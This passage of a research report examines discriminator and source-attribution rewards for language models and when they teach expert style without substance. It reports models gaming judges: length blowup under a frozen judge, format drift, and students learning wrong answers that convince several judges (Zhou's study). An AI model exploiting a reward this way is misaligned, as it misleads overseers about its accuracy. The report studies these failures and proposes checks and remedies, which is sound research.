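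The experimenter should also ask for the facts in forms that none of the models has practised, such as filling in a blank in a letter. The experiment would need a second version with real facts to measure what a rewriter adds from its own knowledge. A checker would list the claims in the rewrites that are not in the original pages, and the experimenter would score questions about those claims separately. In both versions, the experimenter should repeat the shared practice with several question sets, because Wang and Heckel's 16-point spread is larger than the whole gain in this example.

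## Can a model learn substance by being rewarded for passing as the better source?

Rephrasing gives existing text the form of a better source before a model trains on it. A discriminator reward instead trains the model to write answers that a judge attributes to the better source. The reward doesn't depend directly on correctness, yet it reportedly made models more accurate in several recent experiments.

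### How adversarial imitation works

In adversarial imitation, a judge and a model train against each other. Each round has three steps.

1. The model answers a batch of questions for which the developer already has expert answers.
2. The judge trains to tell the expert's answers from the model's.
3. The model trains to write answers that the judge takes for the expert's.

Let D(y) be the judge's estimate of the probability that answer y came from the expert. Step 2 maximises

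E_expert[log D(y)] + E_model[log(1 − D(y))],

where the first term is an average over the expert's answers and the second an average over the model's. In step 3 the model gets the reward r(y) = log D(y), which is zero if the judge is certain that the expert wrote y and negative otherwise. The model writes several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

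*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a variation on this scheme in which the judge learns from pairs. The judge is trained to score a teacher model's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. Before training the student and judge against each other, the researchers found it crucial to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers and train the judge on the same data, so that the two started out balanced.

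The best possible judge is the ideal source classifier described earlier, with the model as the other source, so its score rises with the likelihood ratio. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the learned score as favouring answers more characteristic of the teacher than of the student. The contest with such a judge ends only when every answer is as probable from the model as from the expert. A perfect match would therefore include correctness. If the expert explains lift correctly 95% of the time, the model would too, and it would also copy the expert's mistakes and punctuation.

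Training can stop much earlier if the judge detects only some of the differences between the sources. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 90% of the expert's answers are formal and 95% are correct, while 10% of the model's are formal and 70% are correct. A judge that detects only register gives formal answers a score of 0.9 and informal ones 0.1, so the model learns to write formally. Once 90% of the model's answers are formal, the retrained judge gives every answer 0.5. Every answer then gets the same reward, so training stops with only 70% of the model's answers correct.

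Once the model matches the expert's register, a judge that also detects correctness would give correct answers a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58 of coming from the expert and false ones 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14, so the model would still gain by being right. Matching the expert's style may even help, because it leaves correctness as the main difference for the judge to use.

### A judge that sees eight numbers

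Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a judge that receives eight numbers about each answer instead of its text: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from the language model Gemma 3 27B, the answer's length, and five topic proportions calculated from its words. The judge is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 terms. Wiliński and colleagues show that this judge can do no better than chance exactly when the expert's and the model's answers have the same average on every term. Other differences between the two sets of answers don't affect the judge.

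Swapping "upper" and "lower" in a sentence about the two airstreams would not change the answer's length or topic proportions, just as it would not change the word counts used by GPT-3's filter. So the judge can reward the correct physics only if Gemma detects the error and gives the answer containing it a lower score.

The researchers used this judge, which they kept retraining, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Despite the paper's title, the expert answers came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children. After ordinary training on those answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the Qwen model's answers to the original version's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training with the judge's reward raised this to 85.8%. Gemini judged which answer was better for the audience and did not check facts, and the researchers acknowledge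 that part of the gain may reflect its preferences in style or length.

The reward also beat a simpler one that averaged Gemma's two ratings, which scored 73.8% from the same starting point. This suggests that comparing with the expert helped. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a small Gemma model, the simple average scored higher, 75.9% to 61.8%.

A separate test shows that recognising a source is a different skill from recognising a good answer. Judges of this kind separated GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, with an AUROC of 0.875. The researchers then used the judges to pick the best of 16 answers by the smaller model. Gemini preferred the pick to a random alternative only 58.2% of the time, although the 16 answers were often similar, so the choice could make little difference. In another check, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one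 with the expert instructions and one without, and the AUROC fell to 0.676. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the two models, not from the behaviour the instructions asked for.

### A judge that works through the problem

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used a judge that can reason. In its method, RARO, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about both answers, and then picks one or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's. In the math experiments, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.

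The tie option is meant for when the policy is nearly as good as the expert. Without it, the critic would have to guess, and the policy's rewards would be mostly noise. A tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55, so it does better to declare one whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. During training, it came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model had to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath is a large set of math problems. In the third task, the model wrote poems from short descriptions, and GPT-5 compared each poem with a published one.

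| Task and model size | Starting model | Training on expert answers | RARO | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the published one, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

On Countdown, RARO did nearly as well as rewarding correct answers directly. The trained model also learned to search. In one published example, it tried 19 combinations, labeling each too high or too low, before it found one that worked.

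These math results are good evidence that a model can learn substance from a source label, but the setup left little style to imitate. The researchers discarded the worked solutions that came with DeepMath, and in their published examples the critic compares bare final answers and is asked which is correct, not which one the expert wrote. Given two answers to an integral, the critic solved the problem itself, got π, and picked the answer that matched. Because the expert is nearly always right, the source label nearly always marks the correct answer, so the critic earns its reward by solving the problem.

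The critic was also useful for comparing answers from the same source. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Since all the answers came from one model, the critic must have been responding to something other than source that correlates with correctness.

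The poetry result is harder to interpret because style is a large part of a poem's quality and GPT-5 was the only reader. The policy's and critic's rewards also oscillated during training on poems, but not on the math tasks.

Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model on DeepMath. When the critic had to answer without reasoning, it labeled every comparison a tie. The policy then received the same reward for every answer, so learning stalled and accuracy ended at 35.9%, about the same as ordinary training on expert answers.

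Removing the critic's record of old answers did as much damage, with accuracy ending at 35.4%. The full method stores everything the policy has written and draws half of the critic's training cases from that store. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic called every comparison a tie. The researchers suggest that the policy was cycling back to old tricks after the critic had forgotten them.

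Judging answers one at a time instead of in pairs gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point loss from removing ties could be due to chance.

### A teacher that claims the student's answers

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a similar reward from a judge that the researchers didn't train. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to imitate DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model that was also the judge. For each answer, the researchers asked DeepSeek whether it had written the answer itself or, for database queries, whether it plausibly would have. On three of the four tasks, the instructions told it not to judge which responses were better in general. The student's reward is log p, where p is the probability that DeepSeek claims the answer as its own.

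In each run, the student went through 1,000 questions twice, writing four answers to each question each time, for a total of 8,000 answers. The researchers used neither correct answers nor answers written by DeepSeek in this training. They compared the results with those of two more familiar methods: training on DeepSeek's answers and rewarding the student only for correct answers.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Training on DeepSeek's answers | Reward for correct answers |
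|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 12.4 | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 13.0 | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| KodCode (Python programs) | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.4 | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | 59.8% | 11.9 | 61.6% | 59.0% |

The scores are averages over three runs (because of rounding, two of the gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown), and accuracy rose in all 12 runs. DeepSeek also labeled more of the student's answers as its own as training went on, so the student learned both to pass as DeepSeek and to solve the problems.

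The reward worked because DeepSeek mostly claimed correct answers. In one run for each test, among questions that the student had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the correct answers had the higher average reward on 71% of questions for CommonsenseQA, 78% for KodCode, 83% for GSM8K and 90% for Spider. The researchers also measured 22 surface features, such as length, bullet points and hedging words. Correctness explained 14% to 20% of the variation in reward beyond what these features and the difficulty of the question explained. When the researchers accounted for correctness first, the surface features explained only a further 1% to 5%.

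DeepSeek's claims also distinguished between wrong answers. When all four of the student's programs for a KodCode task failed, the program that passed more tests had the higher reward in 61.8% of pairs with different pass rates. A reward for correct answers alone gives all four programs zero, so the student learns nothing from them. This may be why the claims did slightly better than that reward on CommonsenseQA and Spider, though the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

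But the student also learned to pass with wrong answers. Between the first and second pass through the Spider questions, the average probability that DeepSeek would claim an incorrect query rose from 36–40% to 47–49%. For correct queries, it stayed near 95%.

### Editing the answers

To compare the effects of correctness and format directly, the researchers ran a version of the two-by-two test on 100 correct answers from each task. They made an incorrect version of each answer with a small edit, such as changing "796" to "797" or a plus sign to a minus sign. They then added a fixed label, "Candidate response", to the start of both versions. The table shows how far each change moved the reward, log p.

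| Test | Effect of the error | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| KodCode | 2.81 | 0.60 |
| Spider | 4.28 | 0.57 |

The error had a larger effect than the label on all four tests. Because the reward is a logarithm, a drop of 1.25 divides DeepSeek's probability by about 3.5, and a drop of 4.28 divides it by about 72. The label typically changed the probability by a factor of about two. Changes in either direction counted towards the label's effect, which if anything made it look larger.

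This is a weak test of style, though, because the label is one fixed line that leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Rewriting an answer in another register changes nearly every sentence, and the effect could be several times larger. The size of the error effect is also uncertain. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the edit changed only the final answer, so the incorrect copy contradicted its own reasoning. DeepSeek may have been rejecting that contradiction, and a consistent argument for the wrong answer might have done much better. On Spider, 31 of the 100 edits made the query return nothing useful, mostly by limiting it to zero rows, which would look odd even to a reader who didn't know the right answer.

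DeepSeek is also a different kind of judge from the small classifiers that filter web text. It answers 96.3% of the GSM8K questions correctly, and nobody trained it on source labels, so it could not learn which surface markers best separated its answers from the student's. When the researchers asked it whether the same answers were correct, its replies correlated strongly with its claims of authorship on KodCode and Spider (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.89) and less strongly on the other two tests (0.59 and 0.57). Asking a strong model whether it wrote an answer may therefore partly amount to asking whether the answer is correct.

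Even this judge could be strongly swayed by the order of the answers. In a side experiment, the researchers showed DeepSeek one of its own answers next to one of the student's and asked which it had written. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the probability it gave the student's answer was 64 to 66 percentage points higher when that answer came first. The researchers concluded that this version of the test would not make a stable reward, and didn't train on it.

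### When the fooling rate rose and the score fell

The researchers repeated the training with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the judge. They couldn't access its probabilities, so they asked it about each answer ten times. If it identified the answer as its own m times, the reward was log((m + 1) / 12). They ran this experiment once per benchmark. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider.

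On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, while the share of answers that GPT-5 Mini claimed rose from 84.9% to 88.0%. The student had begun writing its final answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, which the scoring program didn't accept. The student may therefore have been as good at arithmetic as before, or better. To find out, the researchers would have to rescore the same answers with a program that reads LaTeX.

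GPT-5 Mini had claimed about 85% of the student's answers as its own from the start, so the reward had little room to improve them. It also did nothing to keep the answers in the format the scorer needed. A format can drift when it doesn't affect the judge's verdict, so the use of LaTeX doesn't show that GPT-5 Mini preferred it. Something similar happened in a Spider run where the reward was DeepSeek's judgment of whether each query was correct. The student began to surround its queries with explanatory prose, which the scorer rejected, and its accuracy fell to zero. The reward had not risen as the format changed, so DeepSeek was failing to penalise the prose rather than encouraging it. The researchers suggest adding a simple format check to the reward.

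## When does that reward produce expert form without expert substance?

A discriminator reward produces expert form without expert substance when it is easier to raise the reward by copying a surface marker than by getting the answer right, and the judge can't detect the errors that remain. In the experiments where accuracy rose, the judge could usually tell right answers from wrong ones, or saw little apart from the final answer. Many judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or are able to but don't check.

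### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, a high score is partly luck. If a measure is the goal plus random noise, and the goal and the noise vary equally, a text that scores two points above average is only about one point better than average. This affects anyone who picks the top scorers from a fixed collection, as a quality filter does.

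In the extremal variant, a rule that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. A judge that has only seen answers of 200 to 400 tokens may have learned something true about length in that range but still badly misjudge an answer of 1,300 tokens.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which makes the grades useless as a sign of learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to this case. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

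In the adversarial variant, another party exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets this variant aside because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. The failures below can be explained without it, since training alone pushes the student towards whatever the judge scores highly.

The causal and extremal variants matter most for a discriminator reward, because the student writes new texts, including some unlike anything the discriminator was trained on.

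The harm depends on which stylistic marker is rewarded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure misses the goal by a very large amount. Register can mislead a judge only so far, because an answer can't become more than fully formal, but an answer can always be made longer.

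### The cheapest reward under a fixed judge

In the invented example, 90% of the expert's answers are formal and 95% are correct, compared with 10% and 70% of the student's. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the judge stays fixed. By the odds ratios derived earlier, making an answer formal adds log 81, or about 4.4, to the reward, while correcting an error adds log 8.1, or about 2.1. The student also has three times as many informal answers as wrong ones.

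| Change | Gain per answer | Share of answers it affects | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every answer formal | 4.4 | 90% | 3.95 |
| Correct every error | 2.1 | 30% | 0.63 |

So correcting every mistake would gain the student less than a sixth of what a change of tone would. The change of tone is also far easier to learn, because formal register is one habit that works for every prompt, whereas each error may need its own correction. Learning that the upper airstream arrives first, for example, doesn't help with a question about tides.

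With an ideal fixed judge, correcting the errors would still add the remaining 0.63 once every answer is formal. But a real judge may miss the errors entirely, and its score may keep rising with some other marker.

Length shows how this can happen even when the judge has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose the expert's answers average 330 tokens and the student's 300, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a straight line in length,

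(330 − 300)(x − 315) / 60²,

where x is the number of tokens. Within the usual range this hardly matters, since an extra 30 tokens add only 0.25 to the reward. But an answer of 1,300 tokens gets 8.2, which is more than formality and correctness add together. Such an answer is more than 16 standard deviations above either average, so neither source would ever write it. The formula says only that the expert would be less unlikely to.

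### What changes when the judge is retrained

Once the student matches the expert's register, a retrained judge can no longer use register to tell their writing apart. The gain from formality then falls from 4.4 to zero, while correcting an error still adds 2.1.

Retraining the judge also corrects the student when it overshoots the expert's style. If all the student's answers are formal, any informal answer must come from the expert, so a new judge scores it highly. If the student writes 1,300 tokens and the expert never does, the new judge will treat that length as a sign that the student wrote the answer. A fixed judge would keep rewarding the excess formality and length.

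But the pressure towards correctness weakens as the student improves. When 90% of its answers are correct, fixing an error adds only 0.75, and at 95% it adds nothing. Any difference the student can't remove, such as a quirk of the expert's spelling, then accounts for more and more of the judge's score.

A retrained judge can use only the differences it can detect. Suppose it detects half of all errors, perhaps the arithmetical ones. It then finds errors in 2.5% of the expert's answers and 15% of the student's, and it can no longer use errors to tell the two apart once the student's detectable errors also fall to 2.5%. The student's accuracy rises from 70% to 82.5% if it gets there by correcting errors, but stays at 70% if it only replaces them with errors the judge can't detect. The judge rewards both outcomes equally because it can't distinguish them.

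This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether judges and students should train together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when they do, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. It also names authoritative tone and formatting as easy targets for a student trained on human preferences. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* argues that a judge that keeps adapting gives stable feedback, while a fixed one is open to exploitation. Both can be right, because retraining only counters the tricks the judge can learn to detect.

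### A frozen judge and a jointly trained one

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* directly compares a frozen judge with one that keeps training. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI chatbot, using its answers to 200,000 user prompts. In one version, they fine-tuned the student on those answers, trained a judge to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, then froze the judge and used it as the reward. In the other, they kept training the judge alongside the student.

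With the frozen judge, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for GPT-5-Chat's answers to the main test prompts. The jointly trained version showed no sign of this over thousands of steps.

The researchers don't report what the frozen judge had learned, but their other figures suggest one possibility. Most of the students they fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers wrote about ten fewer tokens than GPT-5-Chat did on the same prompts. A judge trained on answers like these could learn to attribute the slightly longer answer to GPT-5-Chat, and with the judge frozen, nothing would correct that rule when answers reached 1,300 tokens.

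To score the trained students, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each prompt itself and then rate both its own answer and the student's. A score of 50 means the student and GPT-4o did equally well.

| Model | Score before training | Score after fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers | Score after joint training | Average tokens, before and after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339, 438 |
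| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345, 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322, 439 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329, 395 |

Joint training also did better on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning on the answers sometimes lowered the score. In almost every comparison, human raters also preferred the jointly trained student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

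These scores are ratings of chat answers, and the paper has no separate test of accuracy. There are also signs that form accounts for part of the gain. The 14-billion-parameter student scored higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which got 51.7, although a perfect imitation would only have tied. The gap may be noise, or GPT-4o may have given higher ratings for something the student did more of than its teacher. One candidate is length, since this student's answers were a third longer. Joint training prevented the collapse, but it didn't keep length at the teacher's level. The researchers also reported whichever saved version of each student scored highest among those with an acceptable length.

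Another of their measurements can be hard to reconcile with imitation. The student they fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the jointly trained student did, yet it scored lower. The researchers conclude that joint training better captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", but the experiment doesn't show how much substance the student learned along with the style.

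Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter judge lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, even though a larger judge might be expected to detect more errors. The researchers attribute the drop to the need for the student and judge to be balanced, since a judge that wins easily gives the student little to learn from.

### Which student answers should the judge train on?

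Joint training has its own weakness, because the judge is trained against only the student's current outputs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that moves from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully. The judge's new training data then contains refusals and hardly any invented facts, so it may forget how to recognise invented facts, and the student can return to them. Cai and colleagues suspected the same kind of cycling in their math experiments.

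To address this, the researchers keep a pool of recent comparisons and draw half of the judge's training data from it. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 steps' worth. The student still learns only from its current answers, so old answers affect it only through the judge.

The ideal judge still scores an answer by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, but the student's side of the ratio now includes earlier answers. In the researchers' example, 80% of the teacher's answers are of type A and 20% are of type B, while the current student's proportions are reversed. An answer of type A then scores 2.8 points above one of type B. If half the student's data comes from earlier versions that wrote equal numbers of each type, the gap falls to 2.0. The judge still scores A higher, but a temporary swing in the student's behaviour affects the scores less.

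The drawback is that the judge learns from old answers that no longer quite match the student's current ones. In the invented example, a judge trained mostly on old informal answers would keep rewarding formality after the student's answers had become formal enough. The researchers prove that the pool reduces the average error in the reward only if it steadies the judge more than it biases the judge, which is a reason to keep the pool recent.

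The tests used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion as students, and three other language models scored their chat answers. Averaged over four sets of prompts, training with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than ordinary joint training, and it scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, scorer and prompt set. In one run, the pool reduced the number of times the judge's accuracy fell below chance from six to one.

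The choice of scorer mattered about as much as the method. Ordinary joint training raised the Qwen student's average by 0.6 points with one scorer and 2.7 with another. Like the earlier paper, this one measures only a language model's preference for the answers, so it doesn't show whether a steadier judge was also better at judging facts.

### Robots and irrelevant blocks

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of irrelevant features years earlier. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate people, using a judge that compared camera images of the two. The standard method worked reasonably well when the task was to lift a red block, but it failed when the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task.

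The judge had memorised the starting block positions in the 100 human demonstrations. It could therefore tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts with perfect accuracy, however well the arm moved, so the arm got no useful reward for moving better. Two checks support this explanation. The arm learned much better when the researchers started its attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations, and the judge classified 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's.

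Żołna and colleagues also explain why the problem grows during training. At first, the judge can recognise the robot by its clumsy movements. As the robot improves, that clue disappears, and the judge relies more on the irrelevant differences that remain. Cutting off the robot's attempts early helped, because the judge then rarely saw the robot succeed and kept treating success as a sign of the human. Their main solution penalised the judge for telling the human from the robot by the opening frames, before either had done anything. With both changes, the robot performed at least as well as the human on the lifting task with extra blocks.

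*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same danger in general terms: imitation guided by spurious features may converge on behaviour that isn't meaningful.

The comparison with text is imperfect because the robot couldn't choose where the blocks started, whereas a language model controls every word of its answer. The model can therefore copy most surface markers, and once it has, a retrained judge can't use them to tell its answers from the experts'. This makes a useless reward less likely and a convincing imitation more likely. But a judge that sees the same expert answers on several passes through the data may memorise them, and the model can match those answers only by reproducing them.

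### Imitating ChatGPT, and what followed

A model can learn expert form without expert substance even when no judge scores its answers during training. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The open models improved in style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing these shortcomings, although other tests showed them clearly. A developer who relied on the crowd workers' ratings would have thought that the open models had nearly caught up.

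The finding about problem solving no longer holds up well as a general rule. In 2025, several projects fine-tuned students on a stronger model's reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to its answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* cites four of them, including s1 and DeepSeek-R1. Wang and Heckel's comparison of math models, described earlier, included a student from the DeepSeek-R1 project. That student was the only model that stayed consistently ahead after all the models had the same practice, which is hard to explain as a change of tone.

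Even ordinary answers from a stronger teacher can raise accuracy on a narrow task, as training on DeepSeek's answers did for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

The likely reason is that a reasoning trace shows habits that help a student get answers right, such as checking a result and starting again after a mistake, whereas a confident tone doesn't. In terms of the causal variant, training on a marker is harmless, and even useful, when the marker causes correct answers and doesn't just accompany them. The benefit may not extend to factual questions, because a student can learn a method for new problems from a worked solution, but can learn at most the facts contained in a fluent answer about a medieval treaty. The success of reasoning traces in mathematics therefore doesn't overturn the 2023 finding about factuality.

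### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a judge that decides whether an answer to a question is correct without an expert answer to compare it with. The student and the judge were the same model, Qwen3-4B. It wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou repeated this once and checked the results against the true answers to 1,319 test questions, which the model never saw.

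The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else unchanged, the acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by about three points. So the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the inflation.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the student answer in a fixed format that suppressed its reasoning. This matters because a judge can only be fooled by wrong answers. If a is the student's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

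(1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR,

which can't exceed 1 − a. With an accuracy of about 20%, the ceiling is about 80 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the student could reason freely and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only 8.6 points. The headline figure is therefore a deliberately bad case for this model, but one that resembles any student working on problems it mostly can't solve.

The wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training.

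| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Using all three judges as the reward made the problem worse because the student learned to satisfy them all at once. A fourth judge that was not part of the reward also accepted more wrong answers.

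Zhou argues that the errors concern meaning, not style. His evidence is that the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and were cleanly structured but arithmetically wrong. This rules out padding but not style altogether, because a short, tidy layout is also a surface marker, and nobody rewrote the answers to test whether tidiness alone would change the verdict.

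The judge, Qwen3-4B, could do the arithmetic, solving 93% of the problems when it worked on them freely. But when shown finished answers, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, even after being instructed to recompute the result. That rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou required it to write down its own answer first. Cai and colleagues' critic did something similar when it solved the integral for itself before choosing. Whether a judge rewards substance can therefore depend on how it reaches its verdict as well as on what it knows.

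Selection can produce the same gap without any training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then picked one that the judge accepted. Compared with picking a program at random, this widened the gap between the acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

The inflation appeared in only three of five runs that used a Gemma model as both student and judge.

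### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while accuracy on an independent check stays flat. Such a check requires some questions with known answers, and to keep it independent, those answers must stay out of the judge's prompt and the training data. Zhou also found that the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, multiplied by the student's error rate, ranked his settings by how badly they would go wrong. A developer can measure both before training starts.

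When the judge keeps retraining, the average reward is hard to interpret on its own. If the judge can no longer separate the sources, the imitation may be perfect, or the judge may be missing differences that remain. Tracking how many wrong answers a frozen copy of the starting judge accepts is more informative, provided that copy is never used as a reward. Żołna and colleagues' test with new demonstrations also helps, because a current judge that gives low scores to unseen expert answers has memorised the old ones.

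Drift in length is easier to monitor because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Length can drift either way. The judge accepted shorter wrong answers from Zhou's Qwen student, but in the three Gemma runs that went wrong, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the two clean runs, it stayed at 23% or below. Longer answers aren't necessarily a fault, because a student that has learned to show its working will also write more. The developer has to compare the drift with accuracy, using a scorer that can parse the student's current format, unlike the GSM8K scorer that couldn't parse the student's LaTeX.

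## Which remedies separate substance from style?

If a filter or judge rewards style, a developer can change its training examples, its input text, its training method, or the signal it predicts.

### Matching the sources

The most direct change to the data is to pair each encyclopedia article with a forum post on the same topic, of similar length and in the same register. In the invented example from earlier, 90% of the expert texts and 10% of the others are formal. Matching on register lowers the odds ratio for formality from 81 to 1 and leaves the odds ratio for correctness at 8.1, so a false formal text no longer outranks a true informal one. But with 100 texts from each source, the developer could make only 20 pairs, ten formal and ten informal.

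Matching also removes only the differences that the developer thought to match. Research on Wikipedia shows how many can remain, even when all the texts come from one source and editors have judged each one individually. In *Size Matters* (2008), Joshua Blumenstock tried to identify Wikipedia's "featured" articles, which editors choose after a thorough review, by classifying every article of more than 2,000 words as featured. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Size matters*, this rule was right 96.3% of the time, and sophisticated methods barely improved on it. Blumenstock said he could conclude only that "long articles are featured, and featured articles are long".

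The 96.3% looks less impressive because only about a seventh of the articles in the collection were featured, so a classifier that labeled none of them featured would have scored about 86%. In *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia* (2010), Lipka and Stein retested the rule on equal numbers of featured and ordinary articles, all longer than 800 words. Its accuracy fell to 79% for biology and 89% for history. A classifier that used only three-character sequences, such as "ing" or a comma followed by " a", scored 96% for biology and 92% for history. These sequences mostly reflect habits of punctuation and sentence construction, so controlling for length would still have left a style confound.

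*Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (Moás and Lopes, 2023), a review of 149 studies, found that later researchers moved towards neural networks that read the full text. But a better classifier doesn't remove the ambiguity in the label. Wikipedia's guidelines require the best articles to be well researched, comprehensive, well written and consistent with its style rules. Reviewers therefore reward length and polish too, and a classifier can predict their decisions accurately without checking any of the research.

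### Adding poor expert texts and good humble ones

Matching still leaves every expert text labelled "good", including the wrong ones. The developer can break the link between source and label by adding false expert texts to the negative examples and correct forum posts to the positive ones. The table gives the likelihood ratios an ideal classifier would use in the invented example. In the third column, half of the negative examples are false expert texts. The fourth column keeps that change, and half of its positive examples are correct forum posts.

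| Kind of text | Source labels alone | Poor expert texts added | Good humble texts added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and correct | 12.2 | 24.4 | 13.6 |
| Formal and false | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Informal and correct | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Informal and false | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first change alone is enough to rank the informal truth above the formal falsehood, even if false expert texts make up only a quarter of the negative examples. After both changes, half of the positive examples and half of the negative examples are formal, so a classifier that detects only register does no better than guessing. If a real classifier's accuracy then falls to 50%, the developer learns that it can't detect the errors.

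Someone has to find the poor expert texts, but existing collections can help. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021) provides almost a million revisions of Wikipedia articles, labelled by the warning templates that editors use. One of these warnings is for a "non-neutral point of view", which editors can apply because of an article's tone, so a developer interested in correctness should prefer warnings about contradictions or similar faults.

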